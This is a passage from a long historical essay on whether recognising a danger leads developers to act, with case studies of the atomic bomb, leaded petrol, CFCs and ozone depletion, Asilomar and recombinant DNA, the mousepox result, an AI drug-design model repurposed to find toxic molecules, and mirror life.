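Recognising that a bomb was possible led most directly to people building one. Szilard feared a German bomb, so he drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and he later helped Fermi build the Chicago reactor. The letter's importance is debatable. It led to a small committee, but Wellerstein argues in Grace's interview that the decisive push came from a 1941 British report that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research, then took over the work and sped it up. Either way, the people who saw the danger most clearly were among those who did most to speed up the bomb, because they reasoned that they had to.

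That reasoning depended on the threat of a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team, had accepted the work because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their effort, he left. People usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. Forty years later he wrote that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. Among the minority who worried, the most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity, and those who gave it wanted to debate the bomb's use only after the test. Others stayed because they feared for their careers. Nearly all the scientists knew what they were making, so in this case more awareness would have changed little.

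In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a report on the bomb's political consequences. They predicted that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A few days later, a scientific panel that included Fermi and Oppenheimer advised that it could see no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard then organised a petition against using the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people at the Oak Ridge plant signed it before the military stopped its circulation there on the ground that it implied a usable weapon existed. The petition never reached President Truman.

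The Franck committee was right about the arms race, and officials with far more influence agreed. Bush pressed the Secretary of War to accept international control of atomic weapons, and in September 1945 he warned Truman of a secret race with Russia. By then the bomb had given its owners an advantage, and neither government trusted the other enough to give it up. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

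Bravo did more to change policy than any of these warnings. After studying Japanese scientists' data on the fallout, Rotblat concluded that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission and that it was therefore far dirtier than the American government had let people believe. Public alarm over fallout grew into an international campaign against testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

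## Leaded petrol and CFCs

The physicists of 1939 knew that an atomic bomb would be a weapon, but ordinary commercial products can also do great harm. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, led the development of two such products for General Motors within a decade: tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that made engines run smoothly, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases for refrigerators. Because the inventor and the company were the same, the pair is closer to a controlled comparison than historians usually get. However, physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison, whereas in 1930 nobody had the theory needed to work out what CFCs would do.

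### What people knew about lead

An engine knocks when some of its fuel explodes before the flame reaches it, which wastes power. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried tetraethyl lead in a test engine on 9 December 1921, and the engine immediately ran more quietly and gave more power. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, under a name that did not mention lead.

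Alice Hamilton, a physician at Harvard, had by then spent more than a decade documenting lead poisoning in American factories. Tetraethyl lead posed an additional danger because the liquid passes through the skin and reaches the brain. Early in 1923, Midgley had to stop work to recover from lead poisoning. A few weeks earlier, he had replied to a question from the US Surgeon General about the danger to the public, writing that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect but admitting that he had no experimental data.

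A rough calculation would have raised doubts about this. The usual dose for a gallon of petrol was about three cubic centimetres of the liquid, which contain 3.2 grams of lead. A car that burned 500 gallons a year would use about 1.6 kilograms of lead, and most of it would leave the exhaust as fine dust. Americans had about 20 million motor vehicles by 1925, so if all of them used leaded petrol at this rate, they would use about 32,000 tonnes of lead a year. It is hard to believe that the amount in the street would be undetectable, though the calculation doesn't show that anyone would fall ill.

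### The dispute of 1924 and 1925

In October 1924 five men died after working with the concentrated liquid at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts hundreds of poisoned workers and at least 17 deaths in the whole affair, while another count is about 15 deaths. Midgley met reporters, washed his hands in the liquid, breathed its vapour for about a minute and said he could do this every day without harm.

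Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about a slower danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which he predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. The Surgeon General held a conference on 20 May, and Ethyl suspended sales until the matter was settled. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, Henderson told the conference that 999 in 1,000 ordinary physicians would probably miss a case of poisoning from inhaled lead. Hamilton argued that a company might control conditions inside a factory but could not control the whole outdoors.

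The companies accepted that the concentrated liquid was dangerous and said careful handling would solve the problem. They had two replies about the exhaust. One was that the country needed the additive to save fuel. An Ethyl executive called it an apparent gift of God, and others said there was no alternative. Kovarik calls that claim false in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (2005). Midgley himself had shown that alcohol also stopped knocking, although it took far more alcohol and no company could patent it.

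The other reply was about the burden of proof. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who worked for the industry, said the companies would give up the additive if anyone produced facts, not just opinions, showing it was harmful. Fermi had a similar idea in 1939 of what it meant to be conservative. But because the additive was being sold, Kehoe's rule meant that the public would be exposed to it while researchers looked for evidence of harm, and the companies were going to pay for most of that research.

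A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease that was harder to recognise. It asked for further government studies, which Congress never funded. Sales resumed. Rosner and Markowitz, in *'Gift of God'* (1985), conclude that the dangers were well known and that public health officials and scientists came under pressure to minimise them.

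### Half a century of leaded petrol

The Ohio study could find only illness that a doctor would recognise after a couple of years, so it could not test Henderson's warning about illness that doctors would miss. Few laboratories could measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s. Kehoe found lead in nearly everyone he tested and took this to mean that it was natural. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist, argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. He had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples in order to measure the age of the Earth, and had no prior concern about petrol.

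The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972. Its staff held that the Clean Air Act let them take prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm, which reversed Kehoe's rule. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the staff had difficulty finding scientists who would support them in public. The introduction of catalytic converters, an unrelated change, also helped them. Lead ruins the converters, which most new American cars had from 1975, so car makers needed unleaded petrol too. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The country ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to do so, ended them in 2021.

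In the terms used earlier, r was high for leaded petrol from the beginning and a was close to zero for fifty years. Hamilton and Henderson, who were the most concerned beforehand, had no power over the product. Midgley did, and he carried on even though he had been poisoned himself. It is hard to say whether he believed his own reassurances. Either way, the history fits the view that incentives decide, and its prediction that work continues until a law or a commercial interest changes.

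### Why the tests of 1930 found nothing

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Frigidaire, a General Motors subsidiary, asked Midgley for something safer. He and the chemist Albert Henne looked for a non-flammable, non-toxic compound with a suitable boiling point, and settled on a CFC. Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. This time the purpose of the work was safety, and the gas was as safe in a kitchen as he claimed. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* reports that the CFC, sold as Freon, had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market by 1938, and that annual sales of CFC aerosol cans reached 2.3 billion by 1968.

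The 1930 tests could show whether the gas burned, corroded metal or poisoned animals at ground level over hours or days. CFCs passed because their chemical bonds are very strong, and for the same reason nothing near the ground breaks them down. They do harm only after rising to a height where the sunlight is harsher, through a reaction that no chemist had yet described. The first theory of how sunlight forms the ozone layer, which Sydney Chapman published that same year, involved only oxygen.

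The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) accepts that CFCs were a case of ignorance until 1974, but argues that people could have taken their novelty and persistence as warning signs, since anyone could have deduced that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. That is true, but a developer could have learned from it only how serious a mistake would be, not whether there was any reason to suspect one, and in 1930 the alternative was a gas known to kill.

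### From a trace gas to a treaty

James Lovelock, a British chemist, invented a detector that could find extremely small traces of gases containing chlorine. On a voyage to Antarctica and back in 1971 and 1972, he found one of the CFCs everywhere in the air, at roughly five parts per hundred billion. He wanted to use it to trace the movement of air. He judged danger by toxicity, and the concentration was too low to poison anyone, so he wrote in 1973 that the gas posed no conceivable hazard.

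The atmosphere contained about as much of the gas as manufacturers had ever made. Lovelock saw this as a sign that it was inert. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what would eventually happen to it. He and Mario Molina submitted their answer in January 1974:

1. Rain, the oceans and ordinary sunlight do not remove CFCs, so they slowly mix upward into the stratosphere, which holds most of the ozone.
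2. At 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light of wavelengths that never reach the ground splits a chlorine atom off the molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The last two steps turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules and free the chlorine to react again. The chain pauses when the chlorine takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride. It ends when the hydrogen chloride drifts down and rain washes it out. A common estimate is that one chlorine atom destroys 100,000 ozone molecules. The chain would then have a 0.99999 probability of continuing after each round, by the formula for a reactor below its threshold, 1/(1 − k).

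Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that damages skin and eyes, so losing it would be serious. Molina and Rowland estimated that sunlight at 30 kilometres would destroy a molecule of one CFC in about 39 days on average and of the other in just over a year. But most of the gas is far below that height, so they put its lifetime in the atmosphere at 40 to 150 years, which meant damage would continue for decades after releases stopped. If releases stay constant, the amount in the air levels off at one year's release multiplied by the lifetime in years. In 1974 the air held about five years' production, so a lifetime of 50 years implied an eventual tenfold rise and one of 150 years a thirtyfold rise.

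This is good evidence that competence can be enough to recognise a danger, once the necessary theory and measurements exist. Only about a year passed between Lovelock's paper and the explanation, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone independently worked out the chlorine cycle at about the same time. Worry also played some part, because a dispute over supersonic aircraft had recently led chemists to study how exhaust gases might destroy ozone. But it was academics who recognised the danger. The manufacturers had not asked where the CFCs went, although they had plenty of chemists and knew exactly how much they were selling.

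DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harming the ozone layer, much as Kehoe had promised for lead. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC aerosols within several years, but other uses grew. Most models predicted an eventual ozone loss of a few per cent. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. The European Environment Agency calls this discovery essentially serendipitous, since it came out of research with another purpose.

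Nobody had predicted the ozone hole. Like the designers of Castle Bravo, the modellers had missed some reactions, in this case on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter. Molina and Rowland had acknowledged in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on particles.

In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by about the end of the century. They signed before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty came thirteen years after scientists recognized the risk, while effective limits on leaded petrol came about fifty years after the first warnings. Better awareness does not explain the whole difference, because a few large companies made most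 of the CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

The European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body, has published two volumes of such histories. The 2001 volume had 14 case studies, including CFCs, and the 2013 volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, added leaded petrol. Most of the cases resemble lead. What the 2001 volume calls "institutional ignorance" (somebody has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not) is more common among them than "societal ignorance" (nobody has it). According to the 2001 volume's preface, quoted in the EEA's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

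The editors' choice of cases produced part of this result. A book about late lessons from early warnings covers cases in which somebody gave a warning and harm followed, which leaves little room for harms that nobody foresaw and almost none for warnings that were wrong. For the 2013 volume, the editors also approached only authors who had already studied their cases extensively. Such authors know the archives, but some may have had a position to defend.

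Studying only disasters can make warnings seem more reliable than they are. Suppose that companies introduce 1,000 products, of which 20 are harmful, and that people warn about 18 of the harmful products and 98 of the harmless ones. A historian of the 20 disasters would find early warnings in 90 per cent of them, but only 18 of the 116 warnings, about 16 per cent, would have been right. A regulator at the time would have had only the warnings to go on. Disasters alone therefore cannot show how often warnings are right, though they can show how people ignored a warning and how long they took to act. A single well-documented case can also refute a general claim, as leaded petrol refutes the claim that people act once they recognise a danger.

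Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the 2013 volume, fills part of this gap by collecting 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence (at least 67 per cent) that the risk was absent. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

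| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion, acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
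| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Critics were still calling ozone depletion a false alarm in 1994, seven years after the treaty, so such an accusation is weak evidence that a risk isn't real. But Hansen and Tickner go too far in concluding that false alarms are rare. Of the 64 cases they classed as real, unsettled or false, 6 per cent would be false alarms if every unsettled risk turns out to be real, and 56 per cent if none does. An opinion piece on the Cambridge Network site objected that their definition leaves out any alarm that did not lead to regulation. It therefore excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which was false and did harm even though no regulator acted on it. Another problem with the definition is that an early ban reduces people's exposure to a product, which removes some of the evidence that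 could have shown it to be safe.

Some of the verdicts are also doubtful, as might be expected from a chapter that calls them subjective. It lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in ordinary amounts. It lists the link between mad cow disease and its human form as unsettled, although most scientists had accepted it years earlier.

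The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the pandemic never came. The decision was defensible given what scientists knew, and the head of the Center for Disease Control apparently thought that distributing a stored vaccine would take too long. But storing it would have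 let officials vaccinate people later if necessary, with much less harm if the warning proved wrong.

Warnings that people act on are the hardest to classify as true or false alarms. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the Y2K computer bug as a possible false alarm for future study. Programmers spent years fixing it and little went wrong in January 2000, as one would expect whether the danger was imaginary or the repairs worked. For CFCs, scientists know the chemistry and can calculate what would have happened without the treaty. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) give a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

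## Biology from recombinant DNA to mirror life

Molecular biologists have argued about the dangers of their own experiments since the early 1970s, much longer than most scientists have. If people in a field can learn to notice dangers sooner, molecular biology should provide evidence of it, because a biologist who trained in 2020 could draw on fifty years of warnings, conferences and rules.

### A telephone call to Stanford

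Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In June 1971 Robert Pollack was teaching on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York when he heard about an experiment that Paul Berg's group at Stanford was planning. They wanted to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody had done anything like it. Pollack, who worked with tumour viruses, worried that the bacteria might give people cancer.

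He telephoned Berg, who was annoyed at first because he thought the risk was tiny. But Berg asked other scientists, and none could tell him it was zero, so he put the experiment off. He later explained that he had often been wrong about how an experiment would turn out, and did not want to live with the consequences of being wrong about this one. Rabi had made much the same point to Fermi in 1939, but it had less effect on Fermi.

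Berg consulted Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and was surprised when Crick had no comment. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, attributes his silence to several causes, including his state of mind at the time, an unexamined optimism about science and a reluctance to pursue social questions when challenged. Few people understood molecular biology better than Crick, so his silence suggests that competence alone does not lead a researcher to offer an opinion, even when asked directly.

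Pollack also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* with a colleague, Joseph Sambrook. According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), they called the dangers of putting the genes of human viruses into bacteria "immense" and asked scientists to consider whether such an experiment needed to be done, not only whether it could be. They never sent the letter, the first written warning about recombinant DNA, because they feared that the laboratory's director, James Watson, would take it as criticism and retaliate. A private call from Pollack, which carried much less risk for him, stopped the experiment.

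*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, finds that the press was already discussing "genetic engineering" widely in the early 1970s, and that in May 1973 *Medical World News* was reassuring its readers that there would be "No Brave New World". But much of this public debate was about altering human beings, and following it would not have led anyone to think of a gut bacterium carrying a tumour virus. People were more likely to think of that if they knew how tumour viruses behave and heard about the planned experiment in time.

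### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

For two years the discussion stayed within a small circle. In 1973 participants in the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids heard that other Californian scientists had found an easier way to move genes into bacteria, and they decided to make their concerns public. In July 1974 Berg and a committee of colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria resistance genes their species did not already have, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee added that scientists should not lightly undertake a third kind, which used other animal DNA.

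The committee included Watson, whose anger Pollack had feared three years earlier. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the easier method, also signed, although they had more to lose from a pause than almost anyone.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the pause. Szilard had made a similar request in 1939, but a single refusal, from Joliot in Paris, defeated it. Berg had several advantages over Szilard. No war was coming, the pause delayed experiments without hiding results, and everyone knew it would end at a meeting within months. The request also came from the field's leaders, whereas Joliot had thought Szilard's came from two refugees.

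The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 140 people came, mostly scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists. *Trust in Science*, which compares Asilomar with the later debate on editing human embryos, describes how the participants partly lifted the ban. Most work could go ahead under precautions that grew stricter as the estimated risk rose, but scientists would still put off the most dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded.

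In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause epidemics, whatever genes scientists put into it. Mouse experiments testing a risk similar to the one Pollack first raised also gave reassuring results. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules substantially from the beginning of 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. Companies have since used recombinant bacteria to make insulin and many other drugs, and nobody has traced an epidemic or a cancer to those bacteria.

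### Two complaints about Asilomar

Watson came to regret signing the letter and said that he and his colleagues had frightened the public over nothing. Others agreed that the scientists had convinced themselves of imaginary hazards, and that some laboratories lost several years of work as a result. If they were right, Asilomar was a false alarm, though it did fairly little harm. It was also a better-designed response than the American swine flu programme of the following year, because its rules could be loosened as evidence came in. Berg could not have had that evidence in 1971, and some of it exists only because the alarm led people to fund the research that produced it.

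Other critics thought the participants had asked too little. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff said the meeting was probably the first time in history that arsonists had formed their own fire brigade. The organisers had left both biological weapons and the alteration of human beings off the agenda. Pollack and Cobb describe the meeting's concerns as purely technical ones about safety, with no real challenge to the legitimacy of the experiments.

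Leaving weapons off the agenda at Asilomar looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had by then begun a secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons, despite having signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972. Matthew Meselson, the molecular biologist who knew most about these weapons and had campaigned against them, was not there, and Cobb argues that he would have added to the participants' understanding. The participants carefully studied the danger of accidents, which turned out to be small. Limiting the agenda to accidents made it easier for scientists to agree and let them settle the matter among themselves.

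Both complaints can be true, since people can exaggerate one risk while missing another. But they make Asilomar an awkward model for anyone who wants researchers to be more aware of risk. The scientists there were aware of risk and acted before any harm occurred, but they probably spent most of their effort on the wrong risk.

The field was not yet commercial, which helps explain why the scientists could act at all. In 1974 no company was selling anything made with recombinant DNA. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first well-known company to try, in 1976. In a 2008 essay, Berg advised scientists facing similar problems to speak up early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field.

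### The mousepox result

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia reported that they had made a virus far deadlier than they intended. They had altered mousepox, which infects mice but not people, in the hope of controlling plagues of mice. The altered virus killed even mice they had vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. People worried that somebody could alter smallpox in the same way and defeat the vaccine.

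In the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the result is less of a surprise than in the usual telling. The researchers had told their reviewers beforehand that the work might create a virus that suppressed the immune system and killed the mice. They had called this unlikely because the mice in earlier tests were genetically resistant to mousepox. Their institution's biosafety committee and a national one both reviewed the proposal. According to Jackson, neither raised any issue beyond routine containment.

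Müllbacher and Lobigs (2001) replied in the same journal that September with *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*. They accepted that the effects of modifying a virus are generally hard to foresee, but they thought this case was an exception. Jackson himself gave them some support. He pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar increase in deadliness in a related virus, and the journal had published comparable work in 1996 and 1998. Other poxvirus specialists had seen this published work.

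It is easier to call a result predictable after it has happened. A scientist reading a proposal may be able to imagine fifty things that could go wrong, only one of which later becomes the subject of a paper. Still, the researchers had raised this possibility in writing, though they badly misjudged how likely it was. They and the committees seem not to have asked what the result would mean for human diseases if it did happen. A committee checking whether a mouse virus could escape and harm people can correctly conclude that it could not, without ever considering that question.

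Once they had the result, the researchers took its significance seriously. They consulted colleagues, including Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, two leaders of the campaign against smallpox, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of their research agency asked the Australian government, which did not object. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, this was partly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what they could create. Secrecy would have kept the method from malicious people, but it would also have kept the warning from careless ones, and it is difficult to know which group is larger.

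The work became public when Ramshaw mentioned it to *New Scientist* during an interview about something else. The press covered it intensely in January 2001, and again after somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists that autumn. *Dual-use decision making* dates policymakers' awareness of the problem to 2001.

### What biologists did with the lesson

In 2004 the US National Research Council gave the name "dual use dilemma" to the problem that the results of beneficial research can also help people who want to do harm. An official advisory board followed. Yet Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), two biologists who served on the board, wrote in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that people had largely ignored dual use until a couple of years earlier. A dispute over two studies from 2011, which had made a strain of bird flu spread more easily, changed this.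 Forty virologists then agreed to pause such work for 60 days and later extended the pause to about a year, but the two studies were already complete. Despite ten years of policy papers, neither team's funders had settled the dual use question before the work began.

Biologists sometimes recognised a danger in their own work without outside prompting. In 2013 and 2014 two American groups separately found a way, known as a gene drive, to make a gene spread through a whole wild population. A gene drive might suppress pests, but it might also disrupt ecosystems on a large scale. Pollack and Cobb report that Kevin Esvelt, a member of one group, told nobody about the idea for a month, not even his supervisor, and that the other group considered not publishing. This fits the view that competence is enough, though the danger followed fairly directly from the groups' goal, since a gene drive is meant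 to spread by itself.

### An invitation to a Swiss conference

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to design drugs for neglected diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how somebody could misuse such software. Its chief executive Sean Ekins, senior scientist Fabio Urbina and two co-authors wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that "the thought had never previously struck us."

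To prepare the talk, the company had its model search for poisonous molecules, which it was normally designed to avoid. In less than six hours the model generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. It predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX. The company did not make any of the molecules.

The paper explains why nobody at the company had thought of this before, in a passage that Ekins reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides for the US National Academies. The researchers had been "vaguely aware" of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but believed that these did not apply to them because they worked on computers. Their purpose had always been to avoid toxicity. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins "had not set our alarm bells ringing". They called themselves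 naive, but also pointed to their training. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes them as saying, "We are not trained to consider it".

The researchers were already working very close to the danger. Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the company had already used the model to look for possible treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's that act on the same target in the body as VX. The run for the conference felt surreal to him because it was so similar to his ordinary work.

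This is about the best direct evidence in any of these cases that able people can fail to see what their own technique could do. It comes from the researchers themselves and reflects badly on them. Unlike Midgley, who weighed the risk of lead in the street and dismissed it, they had not considered the question until somebody asked it, and they then found an answer quickly. They had no financial reason to avoid thinking about it. Ekins told Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that he had not given the idea much thought and that they were running out of time before the talk. They had accepted the invitation partly for the trip to Switzerland.

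Their account may not be fully reliable, because they were describing their earlier state of mind after the result had frightened them, and people enjoy stories about sudden awakenings. But the rest of the record fits it. Urbina told Chemistry World that they had looked for guidance on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none. In contrast, he said, some papers on new language models had more than a page on misuse.

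Experts disagreed about how great the danger was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Radiolab she found the paper "a little bit too alarmist". Making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, and even experts have often failed when they tried to make known agents more harmful. She thought regulation might be premature without better evidence. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins, thought such software could speed up the making of lethal weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is a reason to lower the estimate of the danger, but it doesn't change what the episode shows about recognising risk, because the company had never got as far as considering her argument.

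Recognizing the danger changed what the two men did. Ekins could not sleep and thought of stopping at once. They decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it, encrypted the file, and refused to give it to White House officials who asked. They published a warning but left out details, and the editor and reviewers removed more. They went on designing drugs with AI, which seems reasonable given how useful it is. In his slides, Ekins still asks whether the work should have happened at all.

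### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely of these opposite forms. Nobody has made one yet, and the first would most likely be a bacterium.

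For years, biologists who discussed mirror life mostly liked the idea. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, and the writer Ed Regis promoted it in their 2012 book *Regenesis*. As *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* summarises their case, mirror organisms would not interact with other life, so scientists could experiment with them safely. Factories could grow mirror microbes that no virus would infect.

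In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 co-authors argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe. A technical report of 299 pages set out their reasoning:

1. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so those of people, animals and plants might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium.
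2. The viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check in nature also depend on molecular shape, and most would be unable to attack it.
3. It would find less food, since it could not use many ordinary nutrients. But some nutrients are the same as their mirror image, so it might not starve.
4. If it could grow at all outside the laboratory, even slowly, little might stop it from spreading, and people would have few ways to remove it.

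Mirror life was therefore attractive and dangerous for the same reason: other organisms could not interact with it. Church and Regis had assumed this would make it harmless, whereas the scientists who warned about it in 2024 saw that nothing would be able to eat it or fight it off. Midgley's CFCs were also both attractive and dangerous because they were stable, but the chemistry needed to recognize the danger did not exist in 1930, while most of the biology behind the mirror-life argument was in textbooks well before 2012.

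The first warnings about mirror life date to 1992, according to *"Дзеркальне життя" — дуже погана ідея*, an article on the popular Ukrainian site Focus. In 2010 *Wired* ran a piece whose headline said that mirror-image cells might transform science or kill us all. These warnings had no visible effect on the people working towards mirror cells. They were brief and speculative, and a synthetic biologist could easily suppose that a mirror microbe would starve and die out.

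Working through the argument in detail with people from other fields changed their minds. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the group combined specialists in synthetic biology and mirror molecules with experts in immunology, ecology and biosecurity, and that several members had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them otherwise. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up in 2023 after studying the risks. Church and Esvelt also signed the warning. A biologist who knows how to build a cell doesn't necessarily know what stops bacteria from overrunning a forest, so each specialist could easily have thought that another field would supply the safeguard.

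Adamala's decision is the clearest example in these four episodes of a developer who abandoned a goal because she recognised its danger. It was probably easier than the decision General Motors faced. Adamala and her colleagues put mirror bacteria at least a decade away, no company was earning money from them, and the warning left scientists free to keep making mirror molecules for drugs. Conditions were similar in 1974, which suggests that people are most willing to act on a danger while they still have little to give up.

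### Responses in 2025 and 2026

Officials reacted faster than they had to lead or CFCs. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* lists the main responses. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts, and the US Congressional Research Service published a briefing. Workshops or conferences followed at the Carnegie Endowment, in Paris and in Manchester. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations that September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee mentioned the risks in a report. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the news site kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic in some scenarios, and in July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone anywhere from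 creating mirror life.

So far this has led to a good deal of agreement but very little law. Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism. However, RAND's aim depends on everyone cooperating, and a lasting ban would have to hold even after building such an organism became much easier.

Some scientists think discussion of mirror life has focused too much on its dangers. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, published in May 2026, makes this criticism and also sets out opportunities. At a Biophysical Society of Japan symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, one speaker presented estimates of the economic value of new drugs and materials and argued that making mirror life would speed up their development. Other speakers covered the risks. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, two former members of the American advisory board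 on biosecurity recall that well-meaning and informed people often could not agree about earlier experiments of this kind, because weighing risks against benefits is partly a question of values, which more information would not settle.

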